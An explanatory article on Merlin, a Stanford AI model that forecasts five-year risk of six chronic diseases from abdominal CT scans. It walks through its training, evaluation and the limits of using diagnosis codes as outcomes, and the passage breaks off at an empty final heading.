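# Merlin's five-year forecasts of chronic disease from abdominal CT scans

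## What is Merlin, and why look for future disease in an abdominal CT scan?

Merlin is an artificial intelligence (AI) model for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. It can use a single scan to forecast whether a patient will be diagnosed within five years with each of six chronic diseases: chronic kidney disease, osteoporosis, cardiovascular disease, ischemic heart disease, hypertension and diabetes. In *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report an average AUROC of 0.757 for these forecasts. This means that when one patient went on to receive the diagnosis and another did not, the model gave the first patient the higher risk score about three times in four.

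Louis Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar led the work as graduate students at Stanford University, under the radiology professor Akshay Chaudhari. The team first posted its manuscript in 2024, and *Nature* published the paper on 4 March 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, provided much of the money. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) lists grants from three of its institutes, including the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB). The federal health research agency ARPA-H and the Promedica Foundation also contributed. According to the manuscript, no funder had a role in the design, analysis or writing.

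The team released its code, the trained model and a dataset of 25,494 scans, each with the radiologist's report. It first checked the scans and reports by hand to make sure they contained no personal health information. The scans come from 18,317 Stanford Hospital patients between 2012 and 2018, according to *Merlin Plus*, a set of organ annotations built on the same data. Stanford AIMI, the university's center for AI in medicine, offers its datasets free for non-commercial research.

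### What a CT scan records

During a CT scan, according to NIBIB's *Computed Tomography* (2022), the patient lies on a bed that slides through a ring while an X-ray tube circles the body and sends narrow beams through it. Detectors on the opposite side measure the X-rays that pass through. After each full turn, a computer calculates a cross-section, or slice, usually 1 to 10 millimeters thick, and the bed moves forward for the next one. The stacked slices form a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels.

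Each voxel holds one number, which expresses how strongly the tissue at that spot weakens the X-ray beam. The unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU), after Godfrey Hounsfield, who shared in the invention of CT. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives two fixed points for the scale: distilled water is 0 and air is −1000. If μ stands for the weakening of the beam in a given tissue, then

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / (μ of water − μ of air).

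Fat measures about −50, blood between 30 and 45, and bone as high as 1000. The values for the same tissue vary with X-ray energy, scanner design and reconstruction method. Contrast agents also change them. Soft tissues look much alike on X-rays, so staff often inject an iodine-based liquid that makes the blood vessels stand out. In the Stanford collection, 97% of the scans show the "portal venous" phase, when the contrast has reached the veins that drain the gut.

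An abdominal CT scan shows much more than the organ it was ordered to examine. It covers the liver, kidneys and bowel, as well as the lumbar spine, large arteries, muscle, fat and usually the lower part of the heart.

### Reports, diagnosis codes and foundation models

An abdominal CT scan can contain more than 300 slices, and a radiologist often needs 20 minutes to review them. The radiologist's report has a findings section, which describes each organ system in detail, and an impressions section, which summarizes what matters most for the patient's care.

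The hospital also records the patient's diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Hospitals use these codes for billing too. In the ninth edition, for example, 415 stands for acute pulmonary heart disease and V12.55 for a personal history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Blankemeier and colleagues collected almost three million code entries, covering 16,553 different codes, from the hospital visits in which the scans took place. Many codes have similar meanings, so the team grouped them into 1,692 phenotypes, each a set of codes for one broad condition.

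A diagnosis code describes the patient rather than the image, so someone with a code for hypertension may have a scan that looks normal to any radiologist. The team therefore treated the codes as "weak supervision", a rough guide for training. In the forecasting test, the team also took a new code in a patient's record as the sign that a disease had begun.

Most medical AI does one job. Developers collect images, pay specialists to label them for a single condition and train a model from scratch, then start again for the next condition. With a foundation model, developers instead train once on broad data, which is called pretraining, and then adapt the model to many tasks. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means further training on labeled examples of one task. Merlin's pretraining used 15,331 scans with their reports and codes. The codes are labels, but the hospital had already produced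 them during ordinary care, so nobody had to make new ones. NIH's general description of foundation models as products of "unlabeled" data is therefore not quite right for Merlin.

Pretraining is attractive for forecasting because there are few examples to learn from. The useful ones come from progressors, patients who don't have the diagnosis when they are scanned but receive it within five years. The Stanford team had between 69 and 136 such examples per disease for fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch would have to learn from those few scans both what a kidney looks like and what it looks like some years before it fails. A pretrained model has already learned what a kidney looks like.

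*Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* describes another foundation model for CT, called CT-FM. Its developers pretrained it on 148,000 scans, nearly ten times as many as Merlin's, but used only the images. Merlin is distinctive in combining whole three-dimensional scans with both kinds of hospital record.

Blankemeier and colleagues tested the model on six kinds of task: recognizing findings in a scan, assigning phenotypes, matching scans to their reports, forecasting disease, drafting reports and outlining organs. Disease forecasting accounts for only six of the 752 individual tasks, and it was one of the three kinds for which the team had to adapt the model first. The team named the model after the wizard of legend for his supposed ability to perceive everything in the present, rather than to foresee the future, because the model processes the whole scan at once.

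### Opportunistic screening

Doctors order abdominal CT scans because of pain, kidney stones, injuries or cancer, not to estimate the risk of diabetes. Opportunistic screening means using a scan made for one reason to look for other diseases or risks. *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* traces the term to general medicine, where it referred to preventive measures during an unplanned or incidental encounter, such as checking the blood pressure of someone who came in about a cough. Radiologists extended it to the systematic use of existing images.

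Osteoporosis, for example, weakens the bones and often goes unnoticed until one breaks. The standard test is a separate X-ray examination called DXA, which many people who need it never have. But an abdominal CT scan already shows the lumbar vertebrae, and their density can be measured from it in Hounsfield units.

*Opportunistic computed tomography-based vertebral attenuation for osteoporosis screening* (Atik, Tashimbekov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 patients in Turkey. All had undergone DXA and, within three months of it, an abdominal CT scan for complaints such as abdominal pain or urinary disorders. Without knowing the patients' clinical data, two radiologists marked a small circle in the spongy interior of each lumbar vertebra and recorded the average attenuation inside it. In the first lumbar vertebra, this was 154 HU among patients with normal bone density, 129 HU among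 those with moderately low density and 77 HU among those with osteoporosis. A cutoff of 95.5 HU correctly classified 84.6% of the patients with osteoporosis and 86.4% of those without it.

The results are good, but the setting favored the method. A third of these patients had osteoporosis, far more than one would expect among people who come in with stomach pain, because all of them had also had a DXA test. The scans were also done without contrast. Contrast can raise a vertebra's reading by about 10 to 30 HU, so the cutoff would not carry over to a collection like Stanford's, where nearly every patient had received it. Liu and Ge (2026), in *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue*, regard a low reading as a risk marker and a reason to consider a DXA test, not as a diagnosis.

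Merlin goes further than this by forecasting diagnoses still to come, whereas Atik and colleagues looked for a disease that the patient already had. The radiologists in Turkey also knew where to look. With Merlin, nobody chooses a vertebra or an artery to measure; the model processes the entire scan, and training determines which features count. According to Stanford Medicine's *Opportunistic CT*, the group works this way because most of the information in an abdominal scan goes unused, since the human eye cannot see it or measuring it by hand takes too long.

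The word "screening" could mislead here. The World Health Organization's definition concerns people at raised risk within a seemingly healthy population, but 37% of the patients in the Stanford collection were inpatients and 35% came through the emergency department. In the manuscript, "healthy at baseline" means that patients in the forecasting test had no diagnosis code for the disease in question, though they may well have been ill with something else.

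The number of CT scans explains much of the interest. Blankemeier and colleagues cite over 85 million a year in the United States, about a quarter of them abdominal. Both figures are probably too low by now. The total had already reached 85 million in 2011, according to *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality*. In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 62 million people had 93 million examinations in 2023. About 30 million of these, nearly a third, were of the abdomen and pelvis. Roughly 23 million of those were in people aged 40 or older, the age group in which most of the six diseases appear.

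The same study projects that radiation from one year's abdominal and pelvic CT scans will eventually cause about 39,000 cancers. Ordering a CT scan just to get a forecast would therefore be hard to defend, but analyzing an existing scan adds no radiation.

### How to read an AUROC

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of progressors the model flags against the share of non-progressors it flags, at every possible risk-score cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen progressor has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-progressor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

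Suppose seven patients without diabetes have a scan. Three are progressors, with risk scores of 0.62, 0.40 and 0.21. The other four stay free of the diagnosis and have scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Pairing each progressor with each non-progressor gives twelve pairs. The progressor with 0.62 has the higher score in four pairs, the one with 0.40 in three and the one with 0.21 in two. The progressor therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, almost exactly Merlin's average.

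The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, so it doesn't show whether a patient with a score of 0.40 has a 40% risk. It also doesn't depend on how common the disease is. If a doctor follows up everyone with a score above 0.35, that means three people in the group of seven, two of whom are progressors. With ten times as many non-progressors and the same spread of scores, the AUROC is still 0.75, but the doctor follows up twelve people, and only two of them will develop diabetes.

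Merlin's score of 0.757 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.743 to 0.772. The interval reflects the limited number of test patients, not how much performance varied across the six diseases. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a similar model that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs instead of scans and reports. NIH announced the result as 75% for Merlin and 68% for the other model, and correctly explained that the percentages come from comparing scans of different people.

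Two weeks later, a second NIH text, *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), omitted that point and stated that Merlin predicted which patients would develop the diseases "with 75% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all patients for whom a yes-or-no prediction is right, and it can be high even when the AUROC is no better than chance. In the larger group above, with 3 progressors and 40 non-progressors, a model that gave everyone the same low score and predicted diabetes for nobody would be right about 40 of 43 people, so its accuracy would be 93% although its AUROC was 0.5.

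## How does Merlin turn a scan into a risk score?

Software first converts the scan to a standard size and scale. A neural network then condenses the scan into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers, and six small output layers turn the embedding into six risk scores, one per disease. The network's weights, millions of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. The team set these weights first in pretraining and then in fine-tuning, which used a much smaller group of patients whose later diagnoses were already on record.

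### Preparing the scan

A CT exam usually produces several stacks of slices, called series. Blankemeier and colleagues used the series with the most slices from each exam and oriented every volume the same way, with the first axis running left to right, the second back to front and the third bottom to top.

Voxel size varies between scanners and examinations, so the team resampled each scan to voxels of 1.5 by 1.5 mm within a slice and 3 mm from one slice to the next. Resampling lays a new grid over the scan and estimates the density at each new point from the original voxels around it. A kidney 11 cm long then spans about 37 voxels from top to bottom, whichever machine made the scan.

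The densities needed a common scale too. The team mapped the range from −1000 to 1000 HU onto the range from 0 to 1:

input value = (HU + 1000) / 2000.

Air becomes 0, water becomes 0.5, and anything above 1000 HU, such as metal, becomes 1. The scale covers every tissue, but it puts soft tissue and spongy bone close together. The Turkish study's averages for normal and osteoporotic vertebrae, 154 and 77 HU, become 0.577 and 0.539.

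Finally, the team cropped each scan around its center to 224 by 224 by 160 voxels and padded any scan that was too small. The resulting block of about 8 million voxels measures 33.6 by 33.6 by 48 cm. It is tall enough for the abdomen and pelvis, but a large patient's sides may fall outside it. Resampling also removes some fine detail. Blankemeier and colleagues expect sharper input to improve the model, at least up to the original scan's resolution.

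### From eight million voxels to 2,048 numbers

The network is a ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called kernels slide across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the kernel's pattern. The first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones and can respond to larger structures.

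Engineers designed ResNet152 for photographs, so its original kernels are flat. To give them depth for Merlin, the team took kernels already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and copied each one along the third dimension, a method called "inflation". A flat kernel of 3 by 3 weights becomes a cube of three identical layers, with 27 weights. If the flat kernel responded to a vertical edge in a photograph, the cube responds to the same edge where it continues through three neighboring slices. Further training can then change the three layers independently.

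Merlin did better when the team started from photograph weights. Its average AUROC for recognizing patients' current phenotypes was 0.812, compared with 0.786 when they started from random weights and pretrained the model in the same way. However, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, cite earlier evidence that ImageNet weights often give medical models little or no advantage over random ones, because medical images differ from one another in much subtler ways than photographs do.

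As the scan passes through the layers, the grid becomes coarser and each point on it holds more numbers. At the last hidden layer, only 7 by 7 by 10 points remain, with 2,048 numbers at each. Each point corresponds to a cube of the body 4.8 cm on each side, but it also reflects tissue further away because the kernels overlap. The network then condenses all 490 points into the single embedding of 2,048 numbers.

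Blankemeier and colleagues chose this design by training several networks to recognize phenotypes from diagnosis codes alone. ResNet152 reached an average AUROC of 0.801 when the kernels in its first layer were three slices deep and moved one slice at a time. With kernels seven slices deep that moved two slices at a time, it reached 0.798. A ResNet with only 50 layers also reached 0.798, which suggests that the extra hundred layers contributed little. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, reached 0.789 at best. A Swin Transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, reached 0.736, but it was also much smaller, with 3 million weights. These comparisons all concern diseases that patients already had, so a different design might be better for forecasting.

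### Learning from diagnosis codes

During pretraining, the network learned from the codes and the reports at the same time. Each scan had a label for each of 1,692 phenotypes, set to 1 if the patient received a matching code during the same hospital visit and 0 otherwise. The phenotypes form a hierarchy, so the team also filled in the broader categories. For example, a patient with a code for type 2 diabetes would also be labeled positive for diabetes in general.

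An output layer turns the scan's embedding into 1,692 probabilities. A patient can have many conditions at once, so each phenotype is a separate yes-or-no question, and the model's error on it is the binary cross-entropy. Averaged over the phenotypes, the loss for one scan is

L(codes) = −(1/K) Σₖ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ].

K is the number of phenotypes, 1,692, and Σₖ means the sum over all of them. yₖ is 1 if the patient has phenotype k and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the probability the model assigns to it, and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms in the brackets counts for each phenotype, because the other is multiplied by zero. If a patient has a code for hypertension, it adds 0.11 to the sum when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when the model gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. After each small batch of scans, the training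 software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

### Learning from reports

Reports are free text, with no fixed list of answers to compare them with, so the team used a contrastive method, which trains the model to match each scan with its own report rather than with other patients' reports. Zhang and colleagues, also at Stanford, had developed such a method for X-ray images. Radford, Kim and colleagues simplified it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and applied it to 400 million captioned images from the internet. They had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but found that matching whole captions to images was about four times as efficient as predicting which words occurred in them. Their model, CLIP, was the direct precedent for Merlin's training on reports.

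To match scans with text, Merlin uses a second network, Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical documents that can process up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). This capacity matters because 21% of the findings sections in the Stanford collection exceed 512 tokens, and the original CLIP text encoder stopped at about 76. Merlin turns each scan and each text into an embedding of 512 numbers and compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

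Take a batch of N scans and their N reports, and let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between scan i and report j. The InfoNCE loss for finding the right report for scan i is

ℓᵢ(scan→report) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ].

The numerator contains the similarity between the scan and its own report. The denominator adds up the same expression for all N reports in the batch, including the right one. The fraction is therefore a share between 0 and 1, and it works like the probability of picking the right report. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the shares. For finding the right scan for report i, the formula is the same with the roles exchanged:

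ℓᵢ(report→scan) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ].

The loss for the batch is the average over both directions, as in the restatement of CLIP's formula by *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026):

L(reports) = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(scan→report) + ℓᵢ(report→scan) ].

Suppose a batch has three patients. Patient A has a kidney stone, patient B has a fatty liver, and patient C has a fatty liver and an enlarged spleen. Early in training, the similarities might be as follows.

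| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Scan B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scan C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Let τ be 0.1. For scan A, dividing the similarities by τ gives 6, 4 and 1, and the exponentials of these are about 403, 55 and 3. The right report's share is 403 out of 461, or 0.88, so the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. Scan B has a loss of 0.17. Scan C is more similar to report B than to its own report. Its exponentials are 3, 148 and 55, so the right report's share is only 0.265 and the loss is 1.33. The same calculation down the columns gives losses of 0.05, 0.86 and 0.17 for the three reports. The average of all six losses is 0.45, compared with log 3, or 1.10, for guessing.

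Most of the loss comes from confusing patients B and C. Both have a fatty liver, so the loss will fall only if the embeddings also reflect the spleen. If training raises scan C's similarity to its own report to 0.6 and lowers its similarity to report B to 0.3, the loss for scan C drops from 1.33 to 0.05. With the temperature τ set to 1, scan A's own report would get a share of only 0.41 in the original table, even though it is clearly the best match. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it.

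Larger batches make the matching harder and teach the model more, because some of the wrong reports will closely resemble the right one. Merlin's batches contained 18 scans, so each scan had 17 wrong reports. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 images. Blankemeier and colleagues list larger batches among the likely ways to improve Merlin.

### Why the team split the reports by organ

A findings section covers the whole abdomen, but a few distinctive words may be enough to identify it. If only one patient in a batch has had a kidney removed, the model can match that patient's scan and report without learning anything about the liver or spine. Blankemeier and colleagues suspected that contrastive training would overfit to such short, distinctive passages. They also wanted to test the model later with brief phrases such as "no ascites" (no free fluid in the abdomen), which look very different from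 a full report.

The team therefore used pattern-matching software to divide each findings section into 12 parts, including the liver and biliary tree, the kidneys and ureters, the blood vessels and lymph nodes, and the muscles and bones. Training alternated between full reports and single parts. In a single-part batch, all 18 texts described the same part of the body, so the model had to distinguish, for example, one patient's kidneys from another's. When the software couldn't find the part in a report, the team used the full text.

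The drawback is that Stanford's radiologists use standard wording for normal organs, so descriptions from different scans can be identical. If 12 of the 18 spleen descriptions in a batch are just "normal", they all have the same embedding, and the model can't learn which one belongs to which scan. The scan-to-report loss for each of those 12 scans therefore can't fall below log 12, or about 2.5. The model can still learn from the batch to separate normal spleens from abnormal ones.

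Splitting made the model much better at recognizing 30 findings from short phrases. The F1 score, which combines the share of findings detected with the share of detections that are right, rose from 0.656 to 0.741. Splitting made the model slightly worse at matching scans to full findings sections. It picked the right text out of 64 in 70% of cases, down from 73%. The average AUROC for the five-year forecast was 0.757 with or without splitting.

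### A week on one graphics processor

Pretraining took about 160 hours on a single NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) with 48 gigabytes of memory. In the 2024 version of the manuscript, Blankemeier and colleagues write that conventional vision-language models can need hundreds of GPUs. The team wanted hospitals to be able to train models like Merlin on site, where the patient data already are.

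Memory was the main constraint. Even with two common memory-saving techniques, the processor could hold at most 18 scans at once. The model went through all 15,331 training scans 100 times, in about 85,000 batches that took just under seven seconds each.

Developers often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of its images. The team tried this with zoomed, noisy, rotated and mirrored scans, and the model became worse at recognizing findings. A likely reason is that an altered scan may no longer match its report. In a mirrored scan, for example, the liver is on the left, but the report still describes it as on the right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a milder version without mirroring or rotation also lowered performance. Blankemeier and colleagues suggest that altered images might do less harm in a larger dataset.

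Training on codes and reports together also worked better than training on one after the other. For the staged version, the team trained the network on codes first and then on reports, keeping a small share of the code loss in the second stage to help it retain what it had learned. This model picked the right findings section out of 64 in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for the model trained on both at once.

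### Fine-tuning for the forecast

After pretraining, the network can produce an embedding of any abdominal CT scan. It has not yet been trained to forecast disease, because the codes and reports all describe the patient at the time of the scan. The team therefore added six output layers, or "heads", one for each disease. Each head converts the embedding into a risk score between 0 and 1. Forecasting doesn't use the text encoder, so it requires only the scan. In the team's software package, the five-year forecast is a separate mode from phenotype recognition and report writing.

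The team then trained the network further on patients whose scans it had held back from pretraining. For each disease, progressors counted as 1 and patients who stayed free of the diagnosis for five years counted as 0. Many patients fit neither group for at least one disease, because they already had it or because their records ended too soon. Leaving them out entirely would have wasted scarce data, so the team masked the unusable labels:

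L(forecast) = −Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ [ yᵢₖ log pᵢₖ + (1 − yᵢₖ) log(1 − pᵢₖ) ].

This is the binary cross-entropy again, except that i now runs over the patients in the batch and k over the six diseases. The mask mᵢₖ is 1 if patient i's status for disease k is usable and 0 if it isn't. For example, a patient might already have hypertension at the time of the scan, receive a diabetes diagnosis two years later and develop none of the other four diseases within five years. If the model gives this patient a diabetes score of 0.3, diabetes adds −log 0.3 = 1.20 to the loss. An osteoporosis score of 0.2 adds −log 0.8 = 0.22. Hypertension adds nothing, whatever its score, because its mask is 0, but the patient still contributes to training for the other five diseases.

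All six heads share the same network, which should help the rarer outcomes. Osteoporosis had only about 70 progressors, but all of the about 550 positive labels across the six diseases influenced the shared weights. Some of the diseases are also closely related. For example, narrowed arteries can cause both ischemic heart disease and other cardiovascular disease.

Even so, 70 to 140 progressors per disease are very few for a network of this size. The released file of pretrained weights is 1.08 gigabytes, enough for roughly 270 million numbers across the image and text encoders. With so many weights and so few examples, a network can fit its training data perfectly by using coincidences, such as a metal clip that three progressors happen to have, and then make poor forecasts for new patients.

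Pretraining reduces this danger because the embedding already reflects differences that radiologists chose to describe, and fine-tuning must link those differences to later disease. The team also kept the changes small by using a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and reducing it during training. Neither measure guarantees success, because a single head has about 2,000 weights of its own, many more than there are progressors for any of the diseases.

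Evidence from X-rays supports this approach. Zhang and colleagues pretrained networks on X-rays and their reports, then fine-tuned them for four diagnostic tasks. With a tenth of the labeled examples, these networks did at least as well as networks pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned with all the labels. Cutting Merlin's labels to a tenth left only 9 to 20 progressors per disease and lowered the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.708, a noticeable loss but a modest one for so large a cut.

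### Reports mattered more than codes

Blankemeier and colleagues tested which records the forecast depended on by pretraining versions of the model with some records left out, then fine-tuning each version in the same way. This is called an ablation.

| Pretraining | Average AUROC for the forecast |
|---|---|
| Codes only | 0.73 |
| Reports only, split by organ | 0.758 |
| Reports and codes, full reports only | 0.757 |
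| Reports and codes, split by organ (Merlin) | 0.757 |

The three versions with reports are indistinguishable. Their confidence intervals extend about 0.015 in each direction, and those intervals don't include the variation from training the same model twice. Adding 1.8 million codes to the reports therefore brought no measurable benefit for this task. This is surprising because the task is to predict future diagnosis codes, and one might expect training on present ones to help.

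With codes alone, the model's AUROC was within 0.02 of the full version of Merlin's on five of the six diseases. On osteoporosis, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the full version, and this accounts for most of the difference between their averages. This may be because radiologists describe thin bones and collapsed vertebrae in their reports, while many patients with weak bones have no code for osteoporosis because nobody has tested them.

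With a tenth of the fine-tuning examples, a version of Merlin pretrained only on diagnosis codes had an average AUROC of 0.62, lower than the 0.68 of a network pretrained only on photographs. The full Merlin, which also trained on radiology reports, reached 0.708. This suggests that the reports account for much of its ability to learn from a small number of patients who developed a disease.

Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that reports provide most of the benefit of pretraining across their tasks, and that diagnosis codes may not be worth the trouble where they are hard to obtain. *RadFinder*, a CT model trained on 159,000 pairs of scans and reports, including Merlin's dataset, still combines reports with disease labels. For the five-year forecast, a hospital could probably pretrain on scans and reports alone, but it would still need several years of diagnosis codes for fine-tuning, because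 only later records show which patients became ill.

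## Which diseases were forecast, and what counted as onset?

For the forecasting test, Blankemeier and colleagues counted a disease as starting on the day its ICD code first appeared in the patient's record. They chose six diseases that are common in the United States and that doctors can do more about when they find them early. The manuscript gives these figures for how many Americans have each.

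| Disease | What it is | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Persistently high blood pressure | 120 million |
| Chronic kidney disease | Lasting kidney damage or loss of kidney function | 36 million |
| Diabetes | Persistently high blood sugar | 35 million |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | Fatty deposits in the arteries, which can lead to heart attacks and strokes | 24 million |
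| Ischemic heart disease | Too little blood reaching the heart muscle, usually because of narrowed arteries | 21 million |
| Osteoporosis | Weak bones that break easily | 10 million |

The six diseases overlap a good deal, so good results on all six are not independent of one another. Most ischemic heart disease is atherosclerosis in the heart's arteries, so one heart attack can count as the onset of both. Diabetes and hypertension also damage the kidneys and arteries.

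The choice of diseases goes back to the group's earlier work. *Opportunistic Incidence Prediction of Multiple Chronic Diseases from Abdominal CT Imaging* (Blankemeier, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022) forecast new cases of several diseases with multi-task learning, in which one network learns related tasks together. Merlin takes the same approach, with six output heads on one shared network. *Opportunistic assessment of ischemic heart disease risk using abdominopelvic computed tomography* (Zambrano Chaves, Wentland and colleagues, 2023) combined scans with medical records to assess the risk of a single disease, whereas Merlin forecasts from the scan alone.

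### Four dates and four classes

The team sorted every scan into one of four classes, separately for each disease. The sorting depends on four dates:

- S, the date of the scan
- E, the end of the window, five years after S
- D, the date of the first code for the disease, if there is one
- L, the last date in the patient's record

A patient whose first diagnosis code for a disease predates the CT scan already had the diagnosis. If the first code appears within five years after the scan, the patient is a progressor. A patient with no code by the end of the five years counts as "healthy", provided that their record extends at least that far. A patient whose record stops earlier without a code is censored, meaning the record doesn't show whether the disease developed within the five years.

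Blankemeier and colleagues chose five years to allow enough time for follow-up and, in future studies, for doctors to intervene.

Four invented patients illustrate the rule for diabetes. All were scanned on 1 March 2014, so the five-year window ends on 1 March 2019.

| Patient | First diabetes code | Last record | Class | Label for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | June 2016 | December 2016 | Progressor | 1 |
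| Ben | April 2020 | September 2021 | Healthy | 0 |
| Carla | May 2011 | May 2022 | Already diagnosed | None |
| David | None | October 2017 | Censored | None |

Ben develops diabetes, but he is diagnosed 13 months too late to count. He would count as healthy even if he had cancer at the time of the scan. David's record stops 17 months before the window closes. He may have moved away, changed hospitals or died. Ana's record is even shorter, but it already includes her diagnosis, so the team can use her scan.

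Each scan has its own class, so one patient's scans can be in different classes. If Ana had a second scan in August 2016, that scan would go into the "already diagnosed" class. Some patients must have had more than one scan, because the full collection has 25,528 scans from 18,321 patients.

### One answer for the whole window

Ana's label would be the same whether her first code came in April 2014 or February 2019, so the model isn't trained to predict when in the five years a diagnosis will come. Its score covers the five years as a whole, and a doctor can't read a two-year or ten-year risk from it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH-Funded Researchers Develop AI Model to Assess CT Scans* (2026) includes the phrase "predicting disease onset years in advance". That may be true for many progressors, but others may have received their code within weeks of the scan, and the label doesn't distinguish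 between them.

Time-to-event models keep the timing. One simple version divides the follow-up into years and estimates, for each year k, the chance hₖ that a patient who has no code yet will receive one. The chance of still having no code after t years is then

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

If the chance is 3% each year, the risk is 5.9% over two years and 14.1% over five. Training can also use David, who went three full years without a code. He contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) to the likelihood, the quantity that training maximizes. Ana contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃, because her code came in the third year. This works properly only if people who leave the records are about as likely to fall ill afterward as similar people who stay.

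*Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D* (2024) applies this approach to pretraining models for three-dimensional images. Developers rarely train image foundation models on the years of outcomes in health records. The paper cites Merlin as an example of the usual practice, which is to pretrain on diagnosis codes from around the time of the scan.

### The patients

The collection consists of consecutive abdominal CT exams at Stanford between December 2012 and October 2018. The patients' average age was 54, with a standard deviation of almost 20 years, and 56% were women. About 47% described themselves as non-Hispanic White, 15% as Asian and 5% as Black, while the race or ethnicity of 28% is unknown. Inpatients and emergency patients made up 72% of the total, 16% were outpatients, and 8% were in the hospital for observation.

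These figures describe the whole collection. The forecasting test covered a much smaller group of patients, who may differ from the rest because a scan was included only if the patient's later records met the conditions above.

### A code records a diagnosis, not the start of a disease

Early diabetes, hypertension and kidney disease often cause no symptoms. Patients find out when someone measures their blood sugar, blood pressure or kidney function, which may be years after the disease began. In a press release on another CT study, the Radiological Society of North America calls type 2 diabetes "frequently diagnosed late" (RSNA, 2024). Many cases of chronic kidney disease go undiagnosed.

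Ana, for example, could have had diabetes since 2012 without knowing it. A high risk score from her 2014 scan would then be a detection rather than a forecast. Detection would still help her, perhaps more than a forecast would, since a blood test could confirm the disease the same week. But it wouldn't show that a scan can be used to predict diabetes before it starts. It is unknown how many of Merlin's progressors already had undiagnosed disease when they were scanned.

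Such cases are more likely because the rule requires no minimum gap between the scan and the first code, and no minimum period of records before the scan. A diagnosis one week after the scan counts as much as one four years after. A man who has taken blood pressure pills for ten years might come to Stanford's emergency department for the first time. If his first hypertension code at Stanford is dated after the scan, he is counted as a progressor. Excluding everyone with a code in the first six or twelve months after the scan would remove many of these patients, but it would also shrink an already small group. A blood test at the time of the scan would show whether a patient already had diabetes, and would help considerably in identifying existing kidney disease.

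Some patients' diseases never receive a code. *Automated detection of underdiagnosed medical conditions via opportunistic imaging* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,674 CT scans of Stanford inpatients with the radiologists' reports and the diagnosis codes, looking for sarcopenia (loss of muscle), fatty liver and ascites. Among the scans in which either the software or the report indicated a condition, the share with a matching code was 0.5% for sarcopenia, 3.2% for fatty liver and 30.7% for ascites. Blankemeier and Chaudhari co-wrote the paper, so Merlin's developers knew how incomplete codes can be.

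None of these three conditions is among the six diseases Merlin forecasts, and the shares probably don't apply to those six. Doctors prescribe drugs for hypertension and diabetes and see the patients regularly, which gives them reasons to enter a diagnosis code. The software may also have found sarcopenia in people whom no doctor would diagnose with it. Osteoporosis is probably the most similar to the three, since it can also be visible on a scan without causing symptoms.

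Patients' records can also contain codes for diseases they don't have. For example, a doctor who suspects heart disease may enter its code when ordering a test that later comes back normal. Researchers often guard against this by requiring two codes on different dates, or a code plus a prescription or laboratory result. Blankemeier and colleagues describe no such requirement.

Random errors of this kind would make Merlin look worse than it is. Suppose that a fraction f of the patients in the healthy class really have the disease, and that the model scores them just as it scores progressors. If A is the AUROC with perfect labels, the measured value is

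(1 − f) × A + f × 0.5.

If A is 0.80 and one in ten healthy labels is wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.77. Errors that depend on how often a patient sees a doctor are a bigger problem because they can raise the measured AUROC. Someone with a serious bowel disease returns to the hospital often, and each visit is another chance for somebody to notice high blood pressure. Recognizing the bowel disease on the scan could then improve the model's AUROC for high blood pressure. Someone whose only later visit came six years after the scan could count as healthy, even though nobody at Stanford had measured their blood pressure in between.

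### The scan can lead to the diagnosis

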